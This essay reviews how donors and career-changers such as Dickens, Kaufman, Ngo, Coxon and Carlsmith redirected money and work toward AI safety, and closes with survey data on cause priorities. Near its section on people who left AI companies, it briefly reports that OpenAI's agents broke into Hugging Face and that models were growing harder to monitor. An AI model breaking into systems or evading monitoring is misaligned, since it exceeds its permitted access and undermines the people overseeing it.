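Some donors have published what they gave, to whom and why. Most don't cite a shorter timeline to powerful AI. Of the donors below, only Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise say they changed their donations mainly because powerful AI looks close.

### Michael Dickens

Michael Dickens worried about existential risk for more than ten years without donating directly to reduce it. He funded groups concerned with animals in the long-term future, such as the Sentience Institute, and later funded academic research on how to rank causes. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (Dickens, 2024), he announced that he would instead give $40,000 to AI policy. PauseAI US, which organises protests and lobbies for a pause in AI development, would get $30,000. PauseAI Global, which supports volunteer protesters, and the AI Safety and Governance Fund, which tests messages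 about AI risk, would get $5,000 each.

He wrote that the move mostly didn't come from new beliefs. He said he had accepted the arguments for years but had let his distaste for attitudes among people who worked on existential risk decide where his money went. He thinks present-day animal suffering far outweighs human suffering in total, and they often seemed to disregard it. He also disliked talk of "human extinction" that ignored every other sentient being.

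His own writing suggests that distaste wasn't the only factor. In a footnote, he added that he used to think advocacy for AI regulation was very unlikely to work but now gave it a reasonable chance. He now had the belief that Ana lacked in the example at the start, that a donation can help. He had also become more afraid. His estimate of the risk hadn't really risen, but the threat had become more visceral, and he wondered whether that was making him overweight it. A year later, he recalled that in 2015 he had hesitated to fund AI safety groups because an AI that served humans well might still be bad for animals, a concern unrelated to how he felt about the people in the field.

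Shorter timelines did not cause him to change his giving. In 2024 he thought transformative AI was unlikely within five years. He gave a commenter rough estimates of a 20% chance of superintelligence within ten years and a 30% chance that it would then kill everyone, or 6% overall. Timing did affect what he funded within AI safety. He doubted that technical research would succeed before superintelligence arrived, and because it might arrive early, he preferred blunt regulation now to careful regulation later.

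He also built a model to compare policy with research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. His median guesses were that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. He was very unsure of both figures, so there was some chance that spending would end up close enough to the cost for another $40,000 to determine whether alignment was solved. If both figures had been certain, the extra money would have been worthless, because the total would still have fallen far short. The model estimated that policy was about three times as cost-effective as research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000, while research was more cost-effective if there was close to an even chance of solving alignment without government help.

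Dickens disclosed that he had chosen policy before he built the model, and that he would have changed the model if its results had contradicted his choice. He would have changed his mind only if no reasonable inputs had supported policy. The model therefore shows that his choice fits some defensible set of guesses, but he did not base his decision on it.

He accepts the standard argument that a small donor should pick one charity. He split the $40,000 because one recipient was small and he didn't want to supply too much of its budget, and because he had already paid PauseAI Global before doing the analysis. All the money went to AI safety, so he still gave to only one cause.

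### The argument over PauseAI US

Dickens invited readers to change his mind before he donated. Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Safety and Governance Fund, told him that donations to PauseAI US were likely to do net harm. Samin's main example was a February 2024 protest against OpenAI "working with the Pentagon". According to Samin, OpenAI was only building open-source cybersecurity tools with a defence research agency and discussing veteran suicide prevention with the Pentagon. He said that some protesters felt deceived when they learned this. He also objected to a past claim on PauseAI's website that bad actors would more likely than not use AI to hack everything and shut down the internet. He argued that people who know something about cybersecurity would dismiss everything else said by anyone who made that claim. PauseAI Global edited the claim after he raised it.

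Dickens agreed that the protest's message was misleading, but he didn't think the deception was intentional, and he considered one mistake weak evidence of more to come. He lowered his opinion of PauseAI US slightly but did not change his ranking. Greg Colbourn, who had also given money to PauseAI US, defended it by citing short timelines. He argued that if catastrophe is likely and close, doing nothing is so dangerous that an advocacy group would have to blunder badly to make things worse.

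Colbourn's argument is weaker than it looks, because a high risk of catastrophe makes effective advocacy more valuable but also makes advocacy that discredits the cause more harmful. Samin made much the same reply, saying that manipulation is the kind of thing that backfires and gets everyone killed.

The blogger Scott Alexander raised a broader objection on December 31, 2024. Dickens had listed cases in which people joined AI companies to make them safer and failed. Alexander said Dickens should also count the successes of people who gained power inside a system, such as Abraham Lincoln ending slavery. He suspected that survival might depend on how much computing power AI companies give to safety research when progress is fastest, perhaps on whether executives choose 10% or 20%. If so, protests that turn those executives against safety advocates could do enough harm to outweigh the benefit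 of a few good laws.

Dickens replied that Alexander had changed his mind "toward greater uncertainty". He also thought Alexander's scenario needed alignment to be fairly easy, progress to be gradual and company leaders to be open to persuasion. Alexander accepted the second assumption and thought the third was trivially true, since the companies already had safety teams with budgets. Dickens added that he didn't expect pause protests to work either, and was picking the bad plan that seemed least bad.

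None of this changed the main recipient. The comments were more useful for correcting facts. Dickens had spent only an hour or two reviewing each of 28 organisations and had not shown them his drafts, so MIRI had to tell him that it worked with policymakers. He corrected the post but kept MIRI in fifth place.

### What Dickens changed in 2025

In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) said he planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US. By then he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50% and thought any survival would be due to luck. He also reported that he had given $10,000 to the AI Safety and Governance Fund, twice what he had announced in 2024.

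His largest change of mind concerned animals. In 2024 he had set the subject aside because a well-aligned AI would probably treat animals well. In 2025 he noticed that "probably" left a lot of room. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI aligned with human wishes is bad for animals. With a 50% chance of catastrophe, there is a 50% chance of getting an aligned AI at all, so the bad outcome for animals has a probability of 10%, a fifth of the probability of catastrophe. If the two outcomes are equally bad and equally preventable, and the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to a field's funding, work on AI and animals is the better buy whenever it receives less than a fifth of AI safety's money. Dickens thinks it receives much less than that. (For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 80%, the threshold falls to a twentieth.)

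He still gave only to existential-risk work, because the kinds of advocacy he likes are also very short of money, perhaps even more so than work on animals. He added that a pause would give people more time to work on AI and animals, so the same gift helps both causes. He doesn't expect a pause, but the low odds reduce both benefits in the same proportion, so they aren't a reason to reject the argument.

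He had less evidence for PauseAI US itself. He had reviewed research on protests and found it better than he expected, but the strong studies covered nationwide protests, and he found no good evidence on small ones like those PauseAI US holds. The group's protests hadn't had any big visible effects in the past year, which he took as weak evidence against the group. He had come to think its letter-writing campaigns for and against particular bills might be its most important work, because nobody else was running them.

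### Giving more while there is time

Kaufman and Wise used to give to the global poor. The Life You Can Save's *The Joys of Giving Large* reported that they gave away nearly 60% of their after-tax income and spent little more than $15,000 a year on themselves. According to Swarthmore College's *More Than Most*, they used GiveWell to choose charities and focused on world health.

In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, Kaufman (2026) wrote that his household had been giving half of its income since 2014 but gave 81% in 2025. That came to about $143,000, and they drew roughly $77,000 from savings that year. His main reason was that "transformative AI is coming very quickly". Like Leicht, he also wanted to help build organisations before people enriched by the AI boom started giving more.

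His timeline update is visible in his published predictions. In 2024 he gave about a 10% chance that AI, war or some other major event would make the world weird in hard-to-predict ways by 2026. In 2026 he gave about a 55% chance that the world would have changed substantially by 2028, mainly because of AI. He split that 55% into 10 points for disaster, 10 for a very good outcome and 35 for something strange in between, and told readers not to give the numbers much weight.

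Kaufman reasons that long-term savings are mostly useless if AI goes very badly and unnecessary if it goes very well. They matter only if the world stays financially normal, which he thinks is becoming unlikely. He plans to stop his retirement contributions, which were about $52,000 a year before tax. But he and Wise would still have about $1 million after paying off their house, and with rent from tenants they could count on roughly $100,000 a year before tax. One reader with far smaller retirement savings, who would be hurt much more by being wrong about AI, said the post caused "slight anxiety" and wondered about saving more instead.

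The timeline explains how much the couple gave and when, but not why they chose their cause. Kaufman left a large technology company in 2022 and now works on an early warning system for engineered pandemics, so their donations are much smaller in dollars than they once were. Their giving isn't limited to AI safety. Kaufman's donation ledger lists $22,500 of salary forgone at SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit where he works, for January and February 2026. It also lists political gifts that spring of $7,000 to a campaign in Colorado and $1,200 to one in Delaware.

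Nate Soares, now president of MIRI, told an interviewer in October 2026 that he doesn't save for retirement and hasn't paid into his 401(k), a US workplace pension account, for a decade. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026), he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years.

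Soares's account dates from his time at Google, and employees generally can't keep paying into a former employer's plan, so the headline is misleading in making this sound like a recent decision. It is more informative that he isn't saving for retirement now. That doesn't necessarily mean he gives more, since he could spend the money on rent or holidays. Someone who had saved $10,000 a year over the past decade at a 5% return would now have about $126,000, and Soares will need to make up that kind of sum if he is wrong about the next ten years.

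### A donor who backed his own judgement

Richard Ngo's donations rose more than tenfold in 2025 because he had sold some of his OpenAI shares for the first time. In *My 2025 donations (so far)* (2025), he listed about $460,000 in gifts, of which $360,000 was his own money and $100,000 came from Manifund, a fundraising platform that let him direct some of its funds.

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
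| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong | $100,000 |
| Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons (Manifund's money) | $100,000 |
| Sahil, an independent researcher | $100,000 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems, a research group | $50,000 |
| Janus, who studies how AI models behave | $50,000 |
| Inference Magazine, for a public debate in London | about $25,000 |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, for research conferences | $20,000 |
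| Palladium, a magazine about governance | $15,000 |

Ngo began by giving on behalf of the AI safety community, to things he thought it should fund. By the end of the list, he wanted to fund projects he personally found unusually exciting. Within the same year, he decided he would have given Apart about half as much and not funded the debate at all, a reduction of about $75,000, or 16% of the total. He still felt best about the grants to people whose thinking he knew from long conversations.

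He said he used to attribute the success of early AI safety thinkers, and of investors like Peter Thiel, to luck. He had since come to believe that some people are far better than others, so he lost interest in recruiting large numbers of people and hoping something good would follow. He next planned to hire research assistants for himself, which he expected to use most of the following year's donation budget if it went well.

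There is a decent case for this, since someone with unusual views and direct knowledge of a field can fund work that a committee would reject. But it also removes outside checks, especially when the donor is funding his own research, and feeling more confident in his judgement doesn't improve that judgement. Ngo doesn't really see himself as a model for others. He no longer identifies as an effective altruist, and he doesn't encourage anyone with less than a few million dollars in assets to donate. One reader objected that this excludes nearly everyone, including many people who feel secure enough to give.

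### Donors who refused or turned back

In the early 2010s Peter Hurford, now Peter Wildeford, accepted that the far future mattered far more than anything else but decided to keep giving to GiveWell's top charities. He didn't trust anyone's estimates of how to affect the far future. He pointed out that even in global health, a published estimate that deworming cost $3.41 for each year of healthy life gained contained five errors, and the corrected figure was $326.43. If estimates could be wrong by a factor of nearly 100 where trials and data existed, he expected worse for existential risk, where nobody gets feedback. He compared giving to MIRI to paying $2 for a chance of winning $100 without being told the odds.

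Errors of that size can be in either direction, and a donor can still estimate the value of a speculative donation by averaging over the possible odds. But Hurford also expected people to be biased towards speculative causes, because saving the world is more exciting than buying bed nets and people overestimate their control over events. His argument is therefore a version of the optimizer's curse, and it supports lowering the estimates.

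He later ran the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, one of the 28 groups that Dickens reviewed. A reader searched his old posts for the point where he changed his mind, couldn't find it, and asked him when and why he had. The change didn't necessarily contradict his early essay, in which he said he looked forward to funding speculative causes once they were better proven. He may have concluded that the case for AI risk was now strong enough, or he may have stopped requiring that much proof.

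Another donor spends most of his working time on existential risk but has never switched his donations to it. He gives 10% of his income to charity, all of it to other causes. He calls reducing existential risk a critical global priority, but he regards it as rational self-interest rather than charity because it protects him and his family. He first pledged the money to help the poor, and he now sees himself as its steward. He would redirect it if its intended recipients preferred that, but he thinks they currently don't. This closely resembles the bargain in which a person follows one moral view in their donations and another in their career. His reasoning about self-interest seems weaker than his reasoning about the pledge, because a gift can benefit the giver and still help billions of other people.

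A third donor put 97% of a year's donations into the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk, and then lost confidence in the cause. Reading Thorstad had made him more willing to check claims he used to take on trust, and when he did, his estimates of extreme risks tended to fall. For instance, he had relied on an analysis that implied 630 million deaths from famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. His own estimate of expected famine deaths from the climatic effects of nuclear war before 2050 was 12.9 million. He also doubted that losing control to advanced AI would necessarily be bad. He later wrote that if he were donating then, he would choose animal welfare.

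Nuclear famine provides little evidence about AI, so how far his doubts apply to AI depends on whether AI catastrophes resemble other disasters. A commenter raised this question with Dickens, using the pattern of deaths in war, where losing a tenth of the population is about 40 times as likely as losing all of it. On that pattern, Dickens's 6% chance of extinction within ten years would imply a 239% chance of losing at least a tenth of the population, which is impossible. The commenter put the chance of extinction below one in a million. Dickens answered that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone or nobody, so the record of wars was a poor guide. If Dickens is right, the history of smaller disasters isn't evidence for or against his 6% estimate.

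### Were shorter timelines the cause?

| Person | Change | Main stated reason | Due to a timeline update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens | From animals and research on causes to AI policy | Overrode his distaste, and thought policy more likely to work | No |
| Kaufman and Wise | From half of income to 81% | A short window before transformative AI | Yes, for amount and timing |
| Ngo | From shared priorities to his own research taste | Came to believe that a few people matter far more than others | No |
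| Hurford | Kept to GiveWell's charities, later worked on AI policy | Distrusted estimates for unproven causes | No for the gifts, unknown for the work |
| Existential-risk researcher | Kept his 10% for the poor | An earlier commitment | No |
| Former Long-Term Future Fund donor | Now favours animal welfare | Lower estimates of risk | No |
| Soares | Doesn't save for retirement | Thinks extinction within a decade is likely | Partly, but this isn't a gift |

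Seven cases can't show what share of donors respond to timelines, but they show that people who share a concern about existential risk can disagree about where to give in ways that no forecast would settle. If the expected date of AGI changed, the researcher would still have to decide whether to break a promise, and Ngo would still have to decide whom to trust. The change would matter a great deal to Kaufman, who is spending savings he could otherwise keep.

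The reasons donors state are also weak evidence of what made them change their giving. They write these accounts after they have decided, and Dickens's two posts differ on why he once held back.

### Who publishes an account

Giving What We Can's 10,000 members have pledged 10% of their income, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. But very few donors publish anything like Dickens's review, which took between 28 and 56 hours of research. Those who do tend to have money to give, spare time, a liking for argument and enough confidence in their choice to defend it to strangers. Someone who moved $500 from malaria nets to AI safety after reading one article, or moved it back a year later, probably wouldn't tell anyone. Hurford wrote at length about refusing to fund speculative causes, but a reader who looked for an equally clear account of his change of mind couldn't find one.

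The published cases aren't independent either. Jens Aslaug commented on Dickens's 2025 post that he had given almost $30,000 over the past year, with 70% going to AI policy groups, and that Dickens's posts had inspired a large part of it. He wasn't sure where the money would have gone otherwise. If Aslaug published his own account, a reader might wrongly count him and Dickens as two donors who had reached the same conclusion independently.

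Outsiders can rarely check the amounts. Manifund publishes payments made through its site, including two $100 gifts from Dickens to Lightcone, which match the $200 he said he gave. Most of the larger sums are known only from the donors' own accounts, and several were still plans when the donors announced them.

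## Accounts by people who changed careers

Donors who regret a gift can give differently the next year, but people who leave a profession may lose a salary and years of standing in their field, and often can't get their old job back. Some of the people below changed careers because they had come to expect powerful AI much sooner. Others were bored or burnt out, or had found work they wanted to do more.

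### Established AI researchers

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, according to Fortune (2026). He told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. The move was easier for him than it would be for most people, because he was 75, needed no retraining, and journalists already wanted to hear from him.

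Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, stayed in research but changed what he worked on. In 2023 he told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work. In July of that year he told the US Senate that human-level AI, once thought to be decades or even centuries away, could arrive within a few years or decades. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own.

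Alex Irpan moved to the AI safety team at Google DeepMind in 2024, after eight years in robotics. He writes that he had become one of the most senior people on his old team and needed a change. He had considered moving three years earlier, but then his puzzle team won a contest at MIT and had to write the next one, which took up all of 2022. He was also more interested in how an AI agent makes decisions than in robot hardware, and he expected software agents to work first. Safety research had put him off in the early 2010s because it was too theoretical, but by 2024 much more of it was experimental and suited his skills.

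Irpan puts the chance that AI will wreck everything at around 2%. He multiplied his probabilities for a chain of questions, such as whether AI will develop goals and whether it will seek power. The figure is very rough, since four answers of 38% give about 2% and four of 50% give about 6%. He thinks even a 2% risk is worth working on. By changing careers he gave up some of the advantage of being a specialist, but he expected part of his experience to transfer and had savings or other support if he failed. He said the move might not be permanent and he would reconsider if AI progress stalled.

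Irpan also knows the objection that work in his new field has advanced AI capabilities. Safety-motivated researchers helped discover scaling laws, which companies use to build larger models, and developed the training method that led to ChatGPT. He believes current safety work is making progress anyway, but neither he nor anyone else described here has measurements to support this.

### People from other fields

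Adam Shai had worked towards becoming a neuroscience professor for more than ten years when he quit to do technical AI safety research full-time. A year later, he wrote that the move had been emotionally difficult because he thought of himself as a neuroscientist. He also hadn't known whether he could succeed in a new field or support his family. He wished he had moved earlier, but he was still working in the field, and people who had to leave it might not feel the same way.

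In 2023, Jim Chapman was a 57-year-old urban planning consultant, a year from being able to retire, who hadn't applied for a job since 1994. His son had told him about effective altruism and AI risk, and had suggested that planning for retirement no longer made sense. Chapman (2025) writes that he got tired of just being concerned.

From late 2023 to December 2024, he spent about 740 hours on changing careers. He took three courses, went to four conferences, listened to 100 podcasts and had about 140 one-to-one conversations. His 21 job applications took 11% of those hours, or about four hours each, and none of them got him a permanent job. In the first four months of 2025, he applied for 27 more jobs. In June 2025, after 50 rejections, he became operations director of MATS, a programme that matches new AI safety researchers with mentors.

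Chapman noticed that the skills he was offering MATS were ones he had before he started. In the 740 hours, he mostly learned how the field worked and met people in it. He asked nine of them for advice before his interview, and all three of his references from within the field came from things he had done during the search. A commenter suggested that someone with his decades of experience could do more good by staying in his job and donating. Chapman agreed this might be true, but he was somewhat burnt out and wanted to be personally involved.

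While preparing, he also met someone applying for the same job. MATS would presumably have hired another candidate if he had stayed in urban planning, so readers can't infer his counterfactual impact from his story, however well he does the job.

*An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes a software developer in Canada who tried to move into AI safety and didn't get a single interview. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, first frightened the developer in 2019. The developer then studied calculus and statistics part-time, but made the real change only in 2023, after severe burnout from coding. With partial funding from scholarships, the developer took a master's degree that many Canadian policy staff had taken and wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises. During the degree, the developer sent research summaries to a senior civil servant every couple of weeks and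 completed a government internship.

After graduating, the developer applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to every organisation with openings that was affiliated with the International AI Safety Report. A year after the internship ended, the developer gave up. Officials and researchers had said things like "wow, you sound super-qualified", but there were few jobs, and employers wanted people who had already worked in AI governance.

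The developer had assumed that because governments badly needed people who understood AI, they would be hiring them. Multiplier makes a similar assumption in its worked example of a policy master's, where it counts every year after graduation as a year of useful work. Someone considering such a degree could easily check this by finding ten jobs they would want afterwards and asking the employers what they look for.

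Some employers may also turn down good candidates because of where they have worked. Grant, who has spent over 20 years in public health, reports that several people in AI safety said former government employees were too rigid to fit in. Grant counters that public health staff constantly have to act on new problems with too little information. The 80,000 Hours job board, Chapman's main source of openings, no longer lists mid-career or senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change, so experienced people have also lost a way to compare AI work with the alternatives. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) attributes the change to the year's faster-than-expected AI progress.

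Some people who moved into AI safety from other fields did not start from a forecast of when AGI would arrive. In *why I decided to work on AI safety*, sienkus connects the decision to an accident their father suffered because of neglect and poor planning, not malice, and expects AI to cause harm in much the same way. After quitting a job in 2023, sienkus began researching deceptive behaviour in AI and helping others build the skills for safety work. That motive would be a reason to change careers even if AGI were forty years away.

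### Students

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she worried that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She became a technical writer at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and had no plans to go back, according to Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*.

Blair's fear explains why she stopped studying, but her choice of work also depended on thinking that she could help. Her timeline was extremely short. A student who started in 2023 would normally graduate in 2027, and even Kokotajlo thinks transformative AI is unlikely to arrive by then. Blair may have been acting on a possibility without thinking it likely. If she is wrong, she will have given up an MIT degree, though what she has learned in her job would partly make up for that.

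Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had been active in the university's AI safety club, gave Forbes a different reason to leave college early. He said that if AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, each year of study takes a year from a short working life. This argument assumes only automation, not extinction, but it is a reason to start any job sooner, not just one in AI safety. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, told Forbes that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely.

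A computer science student writing as bell-boy (2025) shared many of Blair's views but stayed out of AI safety. In *thoughts on the eve of agi*, he thought it more likely than not that an AI with the wrong goals would seize power, and he used Metaculus's estimate of a 50% chance of AGI within six years. But he doubted that he could contribute much in that time. His own conversations and a MATS report on what safety organisations were looking for had convinced him that they weren't short of early-career people. Even if he became an excellent research engineer within a year, he didn't expect to reduce the risk noticeably. He decided to meet more people and try more things while he could.

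Like Ana, bell-boy was very afraid but thought he could change little. His argument is weak because it expects a single researcher to noticeably reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. Hardly any will, and Ben's gift was worth making for a reduction of one part in a billion. bell-boy also admitted that researchers like him might become far more valuable as AI improved, but left that question for another essay.

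### People who left AI companies

Jacob Coxon read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school and worried about AI long before he acted on that worry. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* says he joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month programme for people new to AI research. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. A friend argued that this work could endanger the world and tried to persuade him to leave it. Coxon stayed, partly because he assumed that governments would coordinate to slow AI down if necessary.

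He later moved to Anthropic and resigned after four months, in September 2026, at age 27. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models were improving faster and becoming harder to monitor while companies were under pressure to win. He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected competition would eventually force it to. He gave up his Anthropic shares, which would have started to vest two months later, but kept his OpenAI shares. He said he was leaving the industry altogether.

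Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views within a day or so. A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million views, according to Fortune. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", posted when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, had about 1 million in two days. People who resign to warn the public will probably reach an audience closer to Sharma's.

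Within days of Coxon's post, the heads of rival AI companies agreed publicly that development should slow down. His post may have brought forward something that was already becoming possible. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Coxon himself thought that such incidents had made an agreement more feasible.

Other people left their employers but continued the same work. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August 2026. Steven Adler left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years, much of that time leading safety work. Fortune (2025) quotes him calling the race to AGI a "very risky gamble".

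### The dispute over working inside AI companies

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon the next day that he agreed. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls the situation a trap, because people on all sides believe in the risk and none thinks they can stop alone.

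Coxon rejects the usual argument for continuing to develop advanced AI, that someone less careful will build it first if Anthropic doesn't. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he called this a "hubristic gamble" that a company has no right to decide on in its internal chats. He wants much greater certainty that no safer path exists, and he thinks US companies could agree to slow down.

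Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, the group that Dickens funded. In Shapira's interview with her, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she said that nobody can work at Anthropic and be serious about safety. She compared the situation to a train speeding along without brakes, and asked why you wouldn't stop it first. She thinks elected governments should deal with the danger. She also suspects that many people who own shares in AI companies hope, at some level, that their company wins.

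One of the people she called a sellout, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, has published the fullest defence of joining. He left Open Philanthropy in late 2025, after nearly seven years, to help Anthropic write the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. Carlsmith concedes much to the critics. He thinks that AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic could be the company that causes this. He also thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that a wiser world would forbid every current attempt to build superintelligence.

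He joined anyway because he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. He also thinks he could be right to work there even if it didn't, because he judges the choice by the effect of his own work. He supports restraining AI development, but thinks a pause is useful mainly if people use the time to learn how to make AI safe. In his view, companies can help bring about restraint, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger.

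Carlsmith and Elmore could both be right. Suppose a company's first ten safety researchers do 100 units of harm by making the company respectable enough to attract investors and talented staff, and every safety researcher does 1 unit of good. After sixty have joined, they have done 60 units of good and 100 of harm, so the world would be better off if none had joined. But a sixty-first would still add 1 unit of good, because the harm is already done. Carlsmith's reasoning suits someone deciding whether to be the sixty-first, while Elmore is trying to change what all sixty do.

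Elmore's suspicion about money is hard to answer, because people rarely notice when self-interest biases their judgement. Carlsmith says he will arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic and could afford a fall in its shares. He also negotiated the right to publish without the company's approval on anything except his work there, and says he would treat losing his ability to speak out as a strong reason to quit. These are sensible precautions, though he would be the one judging whether they had failed. Hubinger's post is some evidence that senior staff can still speak bluntly, but he wrote it after Coxon's resignation had become famous.

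Carlsmith is least convincing in answering two objections. The first is that most of the danger may come from AI systems that ignore their instructions, which better instructions wouldn't fix. He admits this, but answers that the line between obeying and disobeying may be blurry and that he is unusually well suited to the job. The second is that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who worry about safety. He accepts this too, and says he is "mostly just biting the bullet" on making it worse.

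Nothing he says defends Coxon's job in pretraining. Pretraining makes models more capable, so a researcher who does it can't claim to be staying for safety work. When a friend urged Coxon to leave pretraining, Coxon could have moved to a safety team without leaving OpenAI, and the argument for that was much stronger than the argument that everyone should resign.

### People who stayed out or gave up

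Some people come to believe in the danger and find that their current work is already a reasonable choice. *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization* describes a parent who became more willing to donate to AI safety but saw that other funders had already paid for most of the obvious work, and kept donating to global health and to building up effective altruism. The parent was already doing work that served several causes and didn't expect to be more useful elsewhere. The parent also noticed worrying far more about AI during bad periods in life, which is a good reason not to resign during one.

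In 2018, Andrew Critch told people with savings to quit their jobs and study AI. He has since chosen to work in health technology, which few people would recognise as AI safety. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he describes a slow route to extinction in which companies automate one industry after another until the economy no longer needs living people. He chose his field with that danger in mind.

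Others ran out of money or hope. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, rmoehn (2020) recounts a four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher and asks readers not to leave the field as he did. He calls funding the main requirement because it makes everything else possible, and he had it for only nine months. Mrinank Sharma's account is harder to classify. In a note to readers in *Why I Left Anthropic*, written after his resignation, he said only that he had wanted to say goodbye honestly before "a period of quiet".

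*Changing the world for the worse* is by someone who left a job at an effective altruist organisation in the month that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. It argues that people who take AI risk seriously might do best to stop working on AI. The writer's friends who had spent years building up AI safety feared that their main effect had been to speed up AI. The writer doesn't want to have a large impact without being certain that it will be good.

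One reader replied that certainty is far too high a bar, since it would rule out almost every attempt to help anyone. Another made a better case for caution, arguing that people in AI safety often act for years on weak arguments with no feedback, surrounded by friends who work at AI companies, so their mistakes may tend to speed AI up. That reader suggested favouring smaller projects with quick results. A third pointed out that when people with scruples leave, the people willing to take the biggest risks remain in charge.

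There must be many more failures than these accounts describe. MATS applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Few rejected applicants write essays about it. The Canadian developer, who did, told readers to base their decisions on a survey with a decent sample rather than on that essay.

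### What came first

| Person | What set off the change | Timeline update first? | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | AI smarter than people looked much closer | Yes | Left Google and speaks about the risk |
| Bengio | Human-level AI looked much closer after ChatGPT | Yes | Founded LawZero |
| Blair | Fear of dying before graduation | Yes | Technical writer at a safety nonprofit |
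| Coxon | Faster progress, and companies racing | Partly | Left the industry |
| Chapman | Talks with his son, and some burnout | Partly | Operations director at MATS |
| Canadian developer | GPT-2, then burnout | Partly | Stopped trying |
| Irpan | Wanted a change, and liked the research | No | Google DeepMind's safety team |
| sienkus | A father's accident | No | Safety research and training |
| Carlsmith | A job that suited him | No | Anthropic |

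People's estimates of the risk poorly predict whether they changed careers. Irpan changed jobs because of a risk he put at 2%, while bell-boy stayed out of the field despite putting it above 50%. Irpan could join a safety team at the company where he already worked, and he had skills it could use. bell-boy was still a student and thought the field had enough people like him.

The timing of a move often had little to do with AI either. The developer who was frightened by GPT-2 decided to retrain only four years later, after burning out. Chapman acted when his workload had fallen and he could have retired. For people like them, a shorter timeline may influence the direction of a change they were going to make anyway.

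Their explanations may also have changed since. The writer who quit when FTX collapsed believed for years that they had done it to be happy, and felt guilty about it. They arrived at the argument about avoiding harm later, after a conversation with a friend, and stopped feeling guilty. What would make someone change back is a better test than the reason they give. Irpan passes this test because he says a long stall in AI progress would make him reconsider safety research, even though he didn't move into it because of a forecast.

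## Surveys and experiments on how people choose among causes

Effective altruists have answered a survey about their causes and donations every year or two since 2014, usually with about 2,000 respondents. Psychologists have run experiments on how ordinary people divide small sums between charities. Neither the surveys nor the experiments followed anyone through a decision as large as Kaufman's to spend savings or Chapman's to leave urban planning.

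### How many effective altruists change cause

The nonprofit Rethink Charity asked people in its 2019 survey whether they had prioritised a different cause when they first got involved, and if so, which one. Of the 1,944 people who answered, 42% had changed causes. Among the 784 who described their old cause, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change.

Rethink Charity also reported that 54% of the people who changed cause had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk (53% in the body of its write-up). This figure is the share of changers who picked the long-term future when all respondents had to choose one of five broad areas. The survey didn't ask changers what they had moved to. About 41% of all respondents picked the long-term future, which implies roughly 32% of those who had never changed cause. Changers therefore favoured it by about 20 percentage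 points, which is a large difference, but smaller than readers might assume from the 54% alone.

Some of them may not have been thinking about AI. Of the respondents who had rated climate change a top priority, 46% picked the long-term future when they had to choose a broad area, so someone who moved from global poverty to climate change could easily have ended up in the 54%. When Rethink Charity instead used people's single top priority from a longer list, the answers were more spread out. AI was the most common current priority among people who had started with global poverty, but most of them had moved to other causes.

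The answers also depend on memory, and they leave out everyone who had lost interest in effective altruism by 2019, including anyone who turned against AI safety and quit the movement.

People who called themselves highly engaged were more likely to have changed cause. Members of the LessWrong site were about 20 percentage points more likely than non-members to pick the long-term future, and people who had received 80,000 Hours coaching were 15 points more likely than those who hadn't. These estimates control for other differences between respondents, but the model explained only about 15% of the variation in their choices. The coaching may have changed minds, but people who already worried about AI also had more reason to ask for it.

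### Rising concern about AI

Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the 2024 survey, in which about 1,850 respondents rated each cause on a five-point scale from deserving no resources to being the top priority. Around 70% put AI risk at or near the top, and about as many did the same for global health and poverty. Biosecurity followed at 62%. Only AI risk and animal welfare had ratings that had climbed steadily since the survey first included them, and no other cause's rating rose between 2022 and 2024.

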